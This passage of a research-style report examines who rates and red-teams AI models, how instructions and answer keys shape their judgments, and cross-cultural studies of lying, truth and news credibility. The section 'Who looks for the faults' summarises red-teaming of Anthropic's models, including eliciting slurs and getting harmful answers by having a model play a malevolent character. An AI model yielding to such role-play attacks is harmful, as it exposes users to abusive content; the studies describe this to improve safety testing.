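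Google doesn't publish how many such workers it relies on. Shannon Wait, an organiser with the Alphabet Workers Union, estimates up to 12,000 across seven to ten contracting companies. There is no breakdown by country, so it is unclear whether GlobalLogic's raters are typical.

These reports complicate the common picture, also found in Futurism, of data labellers as often coming from less wealthy countries, such as the Philippines, Pakistan, Kenya and India. That may well be right for data labelling as a whole, which includes many jobs other than judging a chat model's answers. Fraizer recalls a 2023 case in which *Time* found that OpenAI had paid Kenyan contractors less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content, not to judge whether a model's answers were true.

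Working conditions may affect judgments of truth as much as nationality does, since raters in any country need time to look up evidence such as clinical trials. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the US and interviewed 15. Of those surveyed, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Many had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these workers thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. The union was campaigning for these workers, so it had a reason to stress bad conditions.

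### Lists of permitted sources

Contractors also receive guidance on which sources to use. In July 2025, *Business Insider* obtained a spreadsheet from Surge AI, a data-labelling company whose gig workers were helping to train Anthropic's models. It listed websites the workers could use and others they should avoid. *Here's the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic's AI* (Price, 2025) reports that more than 120 sites were permitted, including Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic, the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the US National Archives, a list of UN treaties and ten American universities. The forbidden sites included *The New York Times* and Reddit.

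This is closer to truthfulness than most of what companies have disclosed about their raters. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules leave raters to decide which sources to trust, but here somebody had decided for them. The list would do no harm on the onion question, since a rater in any country who consulted the *New England Journal of Medicine* would find no support for onions. The pharmacy question, however, needs a Kenyan source. The list was headed "Example Sites You Can Use", so a rater might have felt free to go beyond it or might have kept to listed sites such as the Mayo Clinic.

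The list doesn't prove that anyone thought *The New York Times* was unreliable. A company might also avoid a newspaper because it fears a lawsuit, though many of the permitted sites also restrict the use of their content.

Anthropic said that it hadn't known about the spreadsheet and that its vendor had made it. beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* quotes a spokesperson saying this happened "without our involvement". If so, a contractor's staff set part of the standard for what counts as a good source, and the company training the model could not have described that standard.

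Another Surge document, found by the magazine *Inc.*, reached the press in the same month. This guide for contractors, last updated in July 2024, covered what a chatbot may safely say on topics such as medical advice and hate speech, rather than what is true. Surge told *Inc.* that the guide was several years old and only for internal research.

### Residence, instructions and answer keys

Raters follow instructions that other people write, and the company may check their work against an answer key (raters call these "gold answers") that other people also write. A company can change the raters, the instructions or the answer key without changing the other two. The countries where raters live are therefore only a partial measure of whose judgments go into a model, though people often rely on them.

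| Pool | Where the raters lived | What the instructions left open | What researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mostly the US and Southeast Asia | Borderline cases, though researchers answered questions in a shared chat room | Agreement with the researchers' own labels, before hiring |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Mostly the US | Most of what "helpful" and "harmful" meant | Quality of writing |
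| Sparrow | The UK | How to apply 23 short rules | Answers to test questions that the researchers had written |

Suppose a woman in Manila applies to rate answers for a company in California. The test has 20 pairs of answers, and she must agree with the company's researchers on 75% of them, the cut-off OpenAI used for InstructGPT. She agrees on the 14 pairs about arithmetic, grammar and programming. On the six about family, manners and home remedies, she prefers the other answer because she can tell how people around her would take it. She scores 70%, so the company turns her down. A second applicant from Manila has the same opinions but has worked for American clients for years, guesses what the researchers would say, and gets the job. The company can then truthfully report that it has a Filipino rater, but it has lost most of what a Filipino rater could have added.

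The example is invented, and real screening may be gentler. OpenAI applied its cut-off loosely. DeepMind wrote its test questions so that the right response should be clear to anyone who had understood the task, so they test understanding more than opinion. DeepMind also had raters practise on 5 to 10 tasks first, showing them the correct answer and the reasons for it after each one. This practice teaches raters how the researchers think as well as how to apply the rules consistently.

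For plain matters of fact, a correct answer key is useful. If the key says that onions don't cure colds, a company improves its data by rejecting people who insist that they do. But the key's author may not know all the relevant facts. A Californian may write a wrong answer about painkillers in Nairobi, and a rater who lives there then loses marks for giving the right one. A stricter accuracy threshold allows fewer such disagreements. According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic expects its content moderators to maintain 97% accuracy, so a moderator who correctly disagreed with the key on four items in a hundred would fall short. Those moderators judge hateful and violent material, not truthfulness, and Fraizer doesn't report who decides what counts as accurate.

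Instructions can restrict a rater in the same way. InstructGPT's final guide defined "truthful" and gave the Clinton question as an example, so raters in Dhaka and Ohio had to apply the same rule, and neither had any say in it. Raters still disagreed with each other on about a quarter of comparisons, so the guide and the chat room can't have removed all their own judgment. It is unknown how much of the remaining judgment had anything to do with Bangladesh or the Philippines.

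Of the three pools in the table, InstructGPT's was the most international, but OpenAI had selected its members for agreeing with its researchers. Anthropic gave its raters the most freedom to use their own intuitions, and those raters were mostly American. These records suggest that foreign raters had the least room to differ, which their nationalities alone wouldn't show. With three pools this could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to take the InstructGPT survey as evidence that Filipino and Bangladeshi ideas of honesty influenced ChatGPT.

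Records of where Sparrow's raters lived don't establish whether living in the UK made a difference to their ratings. To find out, DeepMind would have had to train a second Sparrow with raters from somewhere else, such as Lagos, and compare the two. No list of nationalities, leaked guide or spreadsheet can replace that comparison, because the model may already have favoured one country's view of a remedy before the raters began. These records are more useful for ruling things out. They show that no rater living in Nigeria worked on Sparrow, though its British raters may have known a great deal about the country.

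### Who looks for the faults

Red-teamers affect a model by deciding which faults its developers get to hear about. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, described 324 people who attacked Anthropic's models, all of them in the US. Almost all came from Mechanical Turk. Of the 115 who answered a survey, 94 were White, ten were Black, three were Asian and one was Hispanic, in a country where nearly a fifth of the population is Hispanic. None was under 25. About two thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. (The paper's table makes 82% of them White, while its text says 79%.)

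Again, a few people did most of the work, with about 50 making roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. Some saved time by asking for an insulting term for one group after another, changing only the group and the first letter of the insult. This was a sensible way to earn money because the site pays by the task.

The researchers asked red-teamers to get the assistant to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and deliberately left "harmful" undefined. After each message, the red-teamer picked the more harmful of two replies, and the researchers used these choices to train a model to score how harmless an answer was. So one group of Americans both chose the attacks and defined harm. Truthfulness was a side issue, since the most common attacks concerned discrimination and hate speech, and the researchers noticed only a small cluster that tried to draw out misinformation.

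There was also little agreement about what counted as a successful attack. Three other people reviewed each of 1,000 attacks, rating its success on a five-point scale. Agreement between them and the original attacker was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Agreement rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

The best evidence that the choice of red-teamers matters is what the 324 crowdworkers missed. Anthropic's staff found informally that they could get harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but the crowdworkers' dataset contains no attacks of that type. None of the crowdworkers asked a model to write harmful code either, although the models had learned some programming. The crowdworkers and staff differed in expertise and probably not in nationality, but a group drawn from one country could also miss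 a whole category of faults.

Ganguli and colleagues couldn't test whether red-teamers from different backgrounds within the US find different faults. They had surveyed the red-teamers anonymously, so they couldn't match the survey answers to the attacks.

Other projects have chosen people for their backgrounds, instead of learning about those backgrounds from a survey afterwards. For *STAR* (2024), 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a company's model in January 2024. A program generated their instructions, such as which rule to get the model to break and sometimes which demographic group to target. When an attack concerned a particular group, people from that group judged whether it had worked. An arbitrator could then read both judges' written reasons.

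In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran a similar project, a red-teaming challenge in which people from nine Asian countries tested models in English and in their own languages. They were looking for cultural bias, and *STAR* looked for broken safety rules, so neither project measured truthfulness. The same approach would work for truthfulness, though. For example, people in Nairobi could try to get a model to mislead them about Kenyan pharmacies, and other people there could use the regulations to judge whether it had.

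## What counts as true, a lie or misleading: experiments across languages and countries

When a company asks raters whether an answer is truthful, honest or misleading, it assumes they understand those words in roughly the same way. Researchers have been testing that assumption since 1981, mostly by giving people short stories and asking whether a character lied. The characters are people rather than AI models, and few experiments asked directly whether a statement was true or misleading.

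### Three features of a lie

The linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay wrote the stories that many later researchers have used. They thought a typical lie has three features: the statement is false (objective falsity), the speaker believes it is false (subjective falsity), and the speaker intends to deceive. Their eight stories covered every combination of these features. They analysed the answers of 67 speakers of American English at a university in California, who rated the statement in each story from 1 (fairly sure it is not a lie) to 7 (fairly sure it is).

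The story of a man who has eaten a cake and denies it has all three features, and it scored 6.96. Stories with only one or two features are more informative. In one, a schoolgirl who wants to miss a maths test tells her mother that she feels ill, then finds to her surprise that she has a fever. She tried to deceive her mother and thought her statement was false, but it was true. The Americans still gave her 5.16. They gave only 2.97 to a nurse who confuses two patients' charts and tells a doctor, wrongly but sincerely, which operation one of them needs. Coleman and Kay concluded that the speaker's belief matters most, followed by the intention to deceive, and that whether the statement is actually false matters least.

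Adha (2023), in *A Cross-Cultural Investigation of the Conception of Lie*, repeated the experiment with speakers of Indonesian, Mandarin Chinese, Hungarian and Russian, and compared the results with earlier replications. Arabic speakers in Mecca ranked the features in the same order as the Americans. Spanish speakers in Madrid and Ecuador also ranked belief first, but they put falsity ahead of intention. Participants in Japan, Indonesia and China ranked objective falsity first. Adha suggests that Indonesian and Chinese speakers may disregard a person's belief altogether when judging whether that person lied, and considers it ethnocentric to define lying everywhere as saying what you believe to be false.

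Those orders are less certain than they look. Adha lists the average rating for each story, so readers can calculate how much each feature raised the ratings by subtracting the average for the four stories without the feature from the average for the four with it.

| Group | Published order | Statement is false | Speaker believes it is false | Speaker intends to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | Belief, intention, falsity | 1.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
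| Mecca | Belief, intention, falsity | 0.8 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| Madrid | Belief, falsity, intention | 0.6 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Ecuador | Belief, falsity, intention | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Indonesia | Falsity, intention | 3.1 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| China | Falsity, intention | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The gap between the first four groups and the last two is large. Falsity added 2.2 points in China and belief only 0.7, roughly the reverse of the American figures. But the finer distinctions mostly disappear. In Ecuador, falsity and intention added the same amount, and in Madrid, intention added more than falsity, contrary to the published order. Belief still affected judgments in Indonesia and China.

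The order of the features can change even within one country. Intention came first in an earlier Hungarian study, but belief came first among Adha's Hungarian respondents. In the Russian data, the story in which belief was the only feature scored lowest of the three single-feature stories. Adha still ranked belief first, partly because slightly more people called that story a lie.

### A true reply that misleads

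One of Coleman and Kay's stories resembles the softened onion answer. John, who has recently started going out with Mary, asks whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also had a date with him the night before.

The average rating for Mary's reply was 3.19 in Mecca, 3.22 in Indonesia, 3.26 in China, 3.48 in the US, 4.12 in Madrid and 4.84 in Ecuador. All are within a point of 4, the middle of the scale. Adha concludes that Indonesian and Chinese speakers judge untruthful implicature to be closer to lying than Hungarians and Russians do, but they rated this story slightly lower than the Hungarians and Russians did. The conclusion fits another story better, in which a boy on his way to a billiard hall tells his disapproving mother that he is going towards the sweet shop.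 Unknown to him, the shop has moved, so his reply is false as well as misleading.

Averages near the middle of a scale often hide disagreement. Among Adha's 119 Russian respondents, 60 thought Mary had not lied, 38 thought she had, and 21 couldn't say. One commented that she "did not lie but evaded the answer." Two Russians picked at random could easily differ more in their judgments than the average Ecuadorian and the average Meccan.

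In *Lying Without Saying Something False*, Reins, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) studied such replies in more detail, asking separately whether the speaker had lied and whether she had misled. They compared 300 people from the United Kingdom with 233 Russians. Most of the 136 Russians in one group were psychology students in Moscow, and most of the other 97 lived in Western countries. In one story, Emma buys a house with inherited money and then wins the lottery. An acquaintance, Clara, asks how she could afford the place. To hide the inheritance, Emma answers, "Well, last year I won the lottery and bought this place!" In another version she says nothing and shows Clara a photograph of herself in front of the house with a giant lottery cheque.

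All three groups mostly judged these deceptions to be both misleading and lies. The main exception was replies that, like Mary's, mislead only because of the question before them. Every group was less sure that those were lies. The students in Moscow gave slightly lower lie ratings than the British participants, most clearly for silent actions such as showing the photograph, where the gap was about a third of a standard deviation. But the students were 22 on average and the British participants were 36, so age could explain some of the difference.

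The Russians living abroad were closer in age to the British participants, and their lie ratings did not differ significantly from the British ones. They still rated the deceptions as somewhat less misleading and less bad. These differences are small, but one of them concerns the word "misleading", which companies use in their instructions.

*Are the Concepts of Truth and Lying Shared Across Cultures?* reports similar results from a much larger comparison. Its 3,660 participants, in Chile, China, Germany, Israel, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Spain, the UK and the US, read statements that were literally true but implied something false, then judged whether the speaker had lied and whether what she said was true or false. The implied content led people to call some of the statements lies, or even false, and the pattern was highly similar in all ten countries. Participants in each country therefore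 called much the same statements lies, but those in one country could still be a little stricter throughout than those in another, as the British were compared with the students in Moscow.

If some people call a literally true statement false because of what it implies, it matters whether a rating form has separate boxes for inaccurate and misleading answers. InstructGPT's definition of "truthful" ruled out both. With separate boxes, one rater might mark the softened onion answer as inaccurate and another might mark it as misleading, although they object to the same thing.

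The choice of story also strongly affects the results. Wiegmann, Willemsen and Meibauer (2021) gave 400 people 14 stories about true but misleading statements, and participants judged the speaker to be lying in ten of them. In one story, Kevin finds an empty cigarette packet, and his wife Sally, who secretly smokes, truthfully says that Evelyn visited yesterday and is a smoker. A researcher who used only a few of these stories could conclude either that misleading truths are lies or that they aren't, depending on which stories she picked.

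Wiegmann (2023), in *Lying with deceptive implicatures*, tested one reason for such differences with 222 native English speakers. They were more likely to call a misleading truth a lie when the story stated the speaker's intention to deceive and the false message she implied. The lottery stories state that Emma wants to hide the inheritance and that Clara comes to believe the wrong thing. Readers of the Valentino story must infer both, which may be why Mary's ratings are so close to the middle.

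### Honest mistakes

Ratings of the nurse who confused the charts varied far more between countries, averaging 1.94 in Mecca, 2.47 in Hungary, 2.97 in the US, 4.59 in Indonesia, 4.75 in Ecuador and 5.44 in China. Adha presents this as a difference between Asian and Euro-American respondents. But Ecuadorians rated her higher than Indonesians did, perhaps because Ecuadorians rated most of the stories highly.

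The anthropologist Eve Danziger found a similar contrast between Americans and speakers of Mopan Maya in Belize. According to Erut's (2021) account of Danziger's results in *Lying*, Mopan participants counted a false statement as a lie even when the speaker had made an honest mistake, while Americans did not. The Mopan participants didn't count a statement as a lie if the speaker wanted to deceive someone but happened to be right. Mopan speakers often talk about people's beliefs and wishes, but they don't treat them as relevant to blame.

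Models make something like the nurse's mistake whenever they state a falsehood with no evident motive to deceive. If a model gives the wrong closing time for a pharmacy in Nairobi, two raters who know the right time will both mark the answer as inaccurate. But if the form also asks whether the answer was honest, they may rate it differently even though they agree about the facts. A rater who thinks like the average American in these experiments will probably pass it, while one who thinks that any false statement is a lie will fail it.

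Some of the high ratings for the nurse may express blame for carelessness. One Chinese respondent gave her the maximum of 7 and commented only that she should quit. Several Indonesians mentioned how serious the consequences could be, and another, who couldn't decide, asked whether it counts as a lie to say something untrue "based on wrong knowledge." Participants had only one scale and may have used it to show disapproval. Reins and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking first how bad the behaviour was, then whether it was a lie.

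Erut found that people in Shuar and Achuar communities in the Ecuadorian Amazon considered a confident prediction a lie if it turned out to be wrong, whatever the speaker had believed or intended. People in 13 other populations didn't. The Shuar and Achuar participants judged promises differently. They thought a mayor who said he would attend an event and never came had lied, but not if an earthquake had prevented him from coming.

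Erut's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that many Shuar and Achuar people think some individuals can know the future, for instance through visions or expert diagnosis. If people should state only what they know, someone whose prediction fails has broken that rule, because they didn't know what would happen. A model that tells someone her cold will be gone by Friday is making this kind of prediction.

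### Why the small and large studies disagree

The small studies seem to show that cultures have different concepts of lying, and the large ones that they share one, partly because the studies tested different things. In the two large studies, the lottery and ten-country ones, the speaker set out to deceive someone with a misleading statement. The small studies found only moderate differences for that kind of case, as the Valentino ratings show. They found the biggest differences for honest mistakes, like the nurse's, and for true statements that the speaker believed to be false, neither of which the large studies included.

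Erut's second experiment covered all of these cases, with 1,307 people in ten countries and revised versions of all eight original stories. All three features raised the lie ratings in every population he analysed. He excluded a group of Shipibo speakers in Peru, whose answers were inconsistent and whose interviewer had translated the stories from Spanish on the spot. In the combined data, the intention to deceive had the strongest effect, followed by objective falsity and then the speaker's belief, which Coleman and Kay had ranked first.

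The results reproduced little of the earlier ranking. In the US and China, the three features had nearly equal weight, so the sharp contrast between those countries in Adha's figures did not reappear. Japan was the only country where the speaker's belief counted for more than falsity, the opposite of what the earlier Japanese study had found. In both Morocco and Ukraine, all three features differed clearly from one another in weight.

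Erut argues that earlier researchers ranked the averages without testing whether the differences between them were larger than chance would produce. That criticism is fair for the small differences. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2, which is plausible for a seven-point scale, the average for a group of 100 people is uncertain by about 0.4 either way. The difference between 3.19 in Mecca and 3.48 in the US for Mary's reply could easily be due to chance.

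But chance cannot explain a difference as large as 1.94 against 5.44 for the nurse. Erut also counts the Indonesian and Saudi results among those he failed to replicate, although he tested people in neither country and his Arabic speakers were Moroccan. The strong Indonesian result rests on 102 people and is neither confirmed nor refuted.

The stories are another weakness. Each combination of features has only one story, so the nurse and the schoolgirl might score differently because of the features, or because a mistake in a hospital is more serious than a missed maths test. Some of the classifications are also debatable. In one story, a sports fan with tickets for a championship rings his boss to say he is ill, and then turns out to have food poisoning. Coleman and Kay classified him as not intending to deceive, but many readers would disagree. Average scores for this story also varied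 the most between countries, from 1.63 in Indonesia to 5.37 in Madrid.

Translation also complicates these comparisons. Japanese researchers used the word *uso* for "lie". Adha cites the linguist Sakaba's argument that *uso* mainly means an untrue statement, and need not imply that the speaker wanted to hide anything or did anything bad. If an experiment finds that Japanese speakers care more about falsity, the reason may therefore be the meaning of *uso* rather than a different view of dishonesty. Russian has several possible translations of "lie", and the choice between them may affect the ratings.

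Even within English, the wording of a question can change what counts as a lie. Erut asked people whether a character "lied" and also whether the character "told a lie", to allow for someone who innocently passes on another person's lie. Intention had the largest effect on judgments of "lied", while falsity and intention affected judgments of "told a lie" about equally. Japanese and Korean have no simple way to express the difference, so he had to use a phrase closer to "transmitted a lie". A company that translates its instructions into Japanese faces the same choice each time the word "lie" occurs.

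Changing the answer options can have an even larger effect. In an experiment by Turri and Turri, government agents are looking for Jacob's friend Mary. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house, so he tells them she is at the grocery store, and by coincidence she is. Participants could answer that Jacob tried to lie and actually did lie, or that he tried to lie but only thinks he lied. Only about 10% answered that he actually lied.

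Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann, in *Lying despite telling the truth*, thought that people had picked the second option to acknowledge that the statement was true. They added that fact to both options, so that people could acknowledge it and still say that Jacob lied. According to Adha, this change reversed the majority, with 81% now saying he had lied, or 58% if the researchers had first drawn attention to whether the statement was true.

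### Two meanings of "true"

Even the word "true" is less clear than raters' instructions make it seem. In *The Ambiguity of ‘True’ in English, German, and Chinese*, Reuter told participants about Maria, whose friend Peter asks whether Tom is at a party. Maria says he is, because Tom had told her he would be there. When Maria and Peter arrive, they learn that Tom changed his plans. Reuter asked participants whether Maria's answer was true or false.

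About 47% of English speakers, 51% of German speakers and 72% of Mandarin speakers said "true", with about 80 people in each group. Reuter argues that "true" can mean either that a statement matches reality or that it fits what the speaker had good reason to believe. Maria's statement fits only the second meaning.

The same people also read about Jennifer, who gives a friend the wrong chemical formula for sugar because her father told her it was right. This time only 13% of English speakers, 13% of German speakers and 30% of Mandarin speakers called the answer true. (The formula the story presents as correct is also wrong, but participants only had to go by the story.) Between 37% and 47% of each group called Maria's answer true and Jennifer's false, so these participants applied different standards to the two questions.

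Mandarin speakers said "true" more often in both cases, by roughly 20 percentage points. Reuter suggests that this may reflect a greater emphasis on authenticity in the Chinese concept of truth. It could also reflect the choice of Mandarin word, because several can mean "true", "real" or "correct". But in all three languages, changing the subject from a party to a formula made a bigger difference than changing the language did.

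If this carries over to AI answers, raters should mostly agree that "onions cure colds" is false, since it is a scientific claim. They may disagree about everyday claims that were reasonable when the model made them. Suppose a model reads on a pharmacy's website that it is open until ten and tells a user so, but the pharmacy had closed early that day. Reuter's results suggest that many careful raters would call the answer true in any of the three languages, and perhaps more of them in China. Instructions that define "true" as "matches the facts at the time" would remove most of this ambiguity.

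Reuter cites a database of word meanings in which 38 languages have a single word for both "true" and "certain". Speakers of these languages may still distinguish the two ideas, but if a translator uses that word in the instructions for raters, the raters could mark down a correct answer for sounding unsure. Researchers have already found this habit in English-language preference data.

Moral and political content can also affect judgments of truth. Mizumoto (2024), in *The linguistic diversity of truth and correctness judgments*, compared English and Japanese speakers and found that such content significantly influenced whether Japanese speakers judged a statement true or correct. The effect appeared both for sentences that contained a pejorative word and for simple sentences without one. Mizumoto leaves open whether the cause is the meaning of the Japanese words, the way people use them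 in conversation, or error. A Japanese rater who marks an accurate but insulting sentence as "incorrect" might therefore be objecting to the insult. If so, a company that uses her label to train a model for truthfulness would be recording offence as inaccuracy.

### Lies that people forgive

People can agree that a statement is a lie but disagree about whether it was wrong. In another of Coleman and Kay's stories, a man thanks his boss's wife for a terrific party after a dismal evening, without expecting her to believe him. Ratings ranged from 4.31 in Mecca to 5.93 in Ecuador, so every group leaned towards calling it a lie. One of Adha's Russian respondents commented that he had lied for a good reason, and another that he had followed the rules of etiquette.

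Adha describes Hardin's study of untruths that people in Ecuador commonly tell to be helpful. Someone may give directions in an area he doesn't know, or a shopkeeper may tell a customer when a product will arrive without knowing. People do this to avoid seeming unfriendly. Hardin's participants still called such statements lies, but considered them acceptable for the sake of the relationship. In Mecca, respondents accepted lying to reconcile a couple or to protect oneself from great danger.

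The Ecuadorian examples resemble the confident guesses AI models give when they lack the answer. Raters who think like Hardin's participants should catch such a guess as well as anyone when their task is to mark whether the model made something up, but they might prefer a friendly guess to a blunt "I don't know" when their task is to choose the better of two answers. Preference data of the kind used for InstructGPT come from such choices. This is speculative, because Hardin studied shopkeepers and passers-by, and people may expect more accuracy from a machine.

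In a 2013 study by Chen, Hu and He, as Erut summarises it, Chinese participants were stricter than Americans about calling false statements lies, but less inclined to condemn them morally. Taken separately, these two results would have led a researcher to opposite conclusions about which group had the higher standard of honesty.

Modesty, which Chinese schools teach as a virtue, is a well-studied case. *When Honesty Meets Modesty* (Ma, Chen and Yik, 2026) reviews research in which Chinese children aged 7 to 11 sometimes denied their own good deeds to appear modest, and did so more as they got older. Older children in particular thought well of characters who did this, while recognising this as lying.

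Ma and colleagues' experiments suggest that honesty matters more than modesty. In the first, 97 children and 49 adults in a Chinese city heard about two people who had each got two out of four answers right, while their classmates had all got four. One admitted it and the other claimed a perfect score. Participants strongly preferred the honest one, with odds of about 15 to 1 that they would pick that person as the warmer of the two. The preference for honesty persisted when the lie was a modest one, but it was weaker among people who recognised the speaker's modest intent. So we should not expect Chinese raters to approve of a modest falsehood simply because their culture values modesty.

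Erut's data suggest that people in different countries agree more about blame than about what to call a lie. When he asked whether each character had done "something bad", the intention to deceive mattered most in nearly every population, objective falsity came second, and the speaker's belief had almost no effect. Among isiZulu speakers in South Africa, falsity mattered nearly as much as intention. But these judgments are about people, and a rater who blames a person for trying to deceive may not know how to judge a model.

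### From stories to AI answers

Most of the stories tell participants things that no rater knows about an AI answer, usually what the speaker thinks and often what the speaker wants. The lottery stories also state what the listener ends up believing. Given all that information, people in different countries mostly agree on whether a statement was misleading. But the experiments did not test whether the same statement would create the same false belief in different places. A rater has to guess whether an answer would create a false belief, and that guess is where her background is most likely to matter.

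The softened answer comes with no stated intention, so it is more like the Valentino story than the lottery one. If raters react to it as people reacted to Mary, they will disagree within every country, and widening the pool will change the balance of opinion only moderately. It might help more to ask raters a clearer question, such as whether a typical reader would come away thinking that onions cure colds.

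Asking raters whether a model was honest is riskier. They cannot see what a model believes, so they may judge its honesty by whether the statement was false. The small studies found large differences between countries on whether a false statement is enough to make a lie. Unless the instructions define honesty for an AI model, raters in California and Jakarta could agree that an answer is wrong but disagree on whether the model was honest.

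## What people find credible: studies of news and sources across countries

Raters in different countries could agree on what counts as a lie and still disagree about whether onions cure colds, because they could differ in what they already believe, which cues they use, or which sources they trust. One rater may believe in the remedy after growing up with it. If neither rater has heard of it, one may judge the AI's answer by how well it reads, while the other looks for the name of a hospital. If the answer cites a traditional healer, both may notice, but only one may trust healers. A company can correct a false belief with evidence and warn raters about a poor cue, but evidence alone may not settle which sources deserve trust.

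Most research on these differences uses news stories or people's statements rather than AI answers. Researchers measure how credible people find this material, sometimes checking those judgments against a record of what was true, but they rarely ask whether a statement was honest or misleading.

### True and false news about South Africa

Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, tested whether knowing a country helps people recognise false news about it. They took ten true articles from South African outlets, on subjects such as politics, crime and sport, and used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to write a false version of each. 56 South Africans and 33 people of other nationalities rated all 20 articles from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true).

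A perfect rater would give every true article a 5 and every false one a 1. The researchers measured how far people's ratings were from those scores, as a percentage of the largest possible distance. The average ratings follow from these figures by subtraction.

| Group | Distance from ideal, true articles | Distance from ideal, false articles | Distance overall | Average rating, true articles | Average rating, false articles |
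|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 40% | 62% | 51% | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Other nationalities | 52% | 55% | 53% | 2.92 | 3.19 |

The average ratings suggest that South Africans believed the articles more overall, whether true or false. They gave the 20 articles an average of 3.45, compared with 3.04 for the others. This could explain why they seem better at recognising true news and worse at spotting false news. A trusting reader's ratings will be closer to the ideal on true articles and further from it on false ones, even if she cannot tell them apart. Schlippe and colleagues also attribute the pattern to trust.

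Neither group could tell true articles from false ones, and both rated the false ones slightly higher. Someone who gave every article a 3 would have been 50% from the ideal overall, which is better than either group did.

Local knowledge may not have helped because of how the false articles differed from the true ones. In one true article, a provincial police commissioner accuses the police minister and senior officers of working with a criminal syndicate. The false version keeps the accusation and the names but adds anonymous insiders who suggest that the commissioner bears a grudge because he missed out on a national post. A South African who had followed the story would recognise nearly all of this, but her knowledge wouldn't help her see that the insiders were invented.

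The two groups used different cues. After each article, participants ticked the features that had influenced them. South Africans ticked personal knowledge of the topic far more often than the others did, but just as often when they were wrong as when they were right (15.5% in both cases). The others relied more on the quality of the writing, which they ticked more often when wrong (26.9%) than when right (22.1%). They ticked logical coherence more often when right (20.0%) than when wrong (11.7%), but South Africans did not.

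These are small differences between small groups, and some could be due to chance. About two thirds of the participants were aged 18 to 24. The comparison group mixed Germans, Bulgarians and Brazilians with Congolese, Sudanese and Zimbabweans, and Zimbabweans may know a good deal about neighbouring South Africa. All the articles were in English, although South Africa has twelve official languages. The study is therefore weak evidence that South Africans are more trusting than other people, but better evidence that familiarity with a subject doesn't protect readers from an invented detail in a mostly true story.

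### False headlines in 16 countries

*Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* reports a much larger experiment, run in early 2021. Arechar, Allen and colleagues recruited 34,286 social media users, about 2,000 in each country, and used 45 headlines about COVID-19, 30 of them false. The headlines came from sources such as the World Health Organization's list of myths and fact-checking sites in several countries. About a quarter of the participants rated the accuracy of 20 of these headlines, and the rest said how likely they would be to share them.

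In every country, people on average rated the true headlines as more accurate than the false ones. Belief in the true headlines varied fairly little between countries, but participants in India believed the false ones more than twice as much as participants in the UK. This looks like a real difference in belief about matters of fact rather than in general trust, because a group that trusted everything more would also have rated the true headlines higher.

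Brazilians and South Africans were better than Americans at telling true headlines from false ones, so this ability doesn't divide simply between rich and poor countries. People tended to do better in countries with more individualistic cultures and more open political systems, but that analysis was exploratory. The samples in some countries were also more educated than the general population, and people in some places had probably seen more of the headlines before.

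In all 16 countries, people who scored higher on a short test of questions with tempting wrong answers were better at telling true headlines from false ones. Their advantage was modest, about 3.4 percentage points for each standard deviation in test score. Still, a company that wants accurate raters could use such a test in any of these countries, and it would learn more about an applicant from her score than from her nationality alone.

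Arechar and colleagues also averaged each headline's ratings within each country. With only 10 ratings per headline, a randomly chosen true headline scored higher than a randomly chosen false one more than 80% of the time in every country. With 15 ratings, the figure rose above 90% in almost all of them.

A pool drawn entirely from one country can be good at sorting fact from fiction, at least for clear claims that people everywhere were discussing. This is some of the best evidence against worrying about narrow pools, but it only measures whether a crowd ranks the true headline above the false one, which a crowd can do while believing both. Suppose people rate the true headline at 70 out of 100 and the false one at 55. Most will probably choose correctly if asked which headline is more accurate, but they will label both true if asked whether each is more likely true than false. A credulous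 pool may therefore do less damage to preference data than to separate true-or-false labels, although its choices will be more evenly split and the reward model will learn a smaller gap.

The researchers also left out headlines specific to one country and claims that mislead without being false. A rater pool from the wrong place should do worst on both kinds of claim.

People's judgments depend on what they are asked, as well as on who is asked. In all 16 countries, people separated true headlines from false ones less well when deciding what to share than when judging accuracy. Asking them to rate the accuracy of one unrelated headline beforehand improved their sharing choices, especially in countries where the gap between the two tasks was large. Raters who choose the AI answer they prefer are in a somewhat similar position, because nobody has asked them directly whether it is true. A company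 could try asking them about accuracy first, though this experiment didn't involve AI answers or paid raters.

Outside experiments, volunteers on the social network X write Community Notes, which add context to posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. In *Multilingual MultiModal Misinformation*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026) gathered posts with images and their notes in seven languages, including Japanese, Portuguese and Hebrew. They found that images that slanted the truth were among the most common types. One post announced a ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on all Apple and Google devices, but the headline pictured below it was about app stores in Italy and other countries.

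This is more like the softened onion answer than a plainly false headline is, because the picture supports part of the claim. Borenstein and colleagues warn that judging such posts often takes specialised knowledge and that crowdworkers struggle to apply detailed categories. They set out to classify misinformation, not to compare volunteers by country, so their work doesn't show whether an Italian would have judged the DeepSeek post better than a Brazilian. But it suggests that the high accuracy of crowds on COVID-19 headlines may not extend to partly true claims.

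### Scientists, gurus and healers

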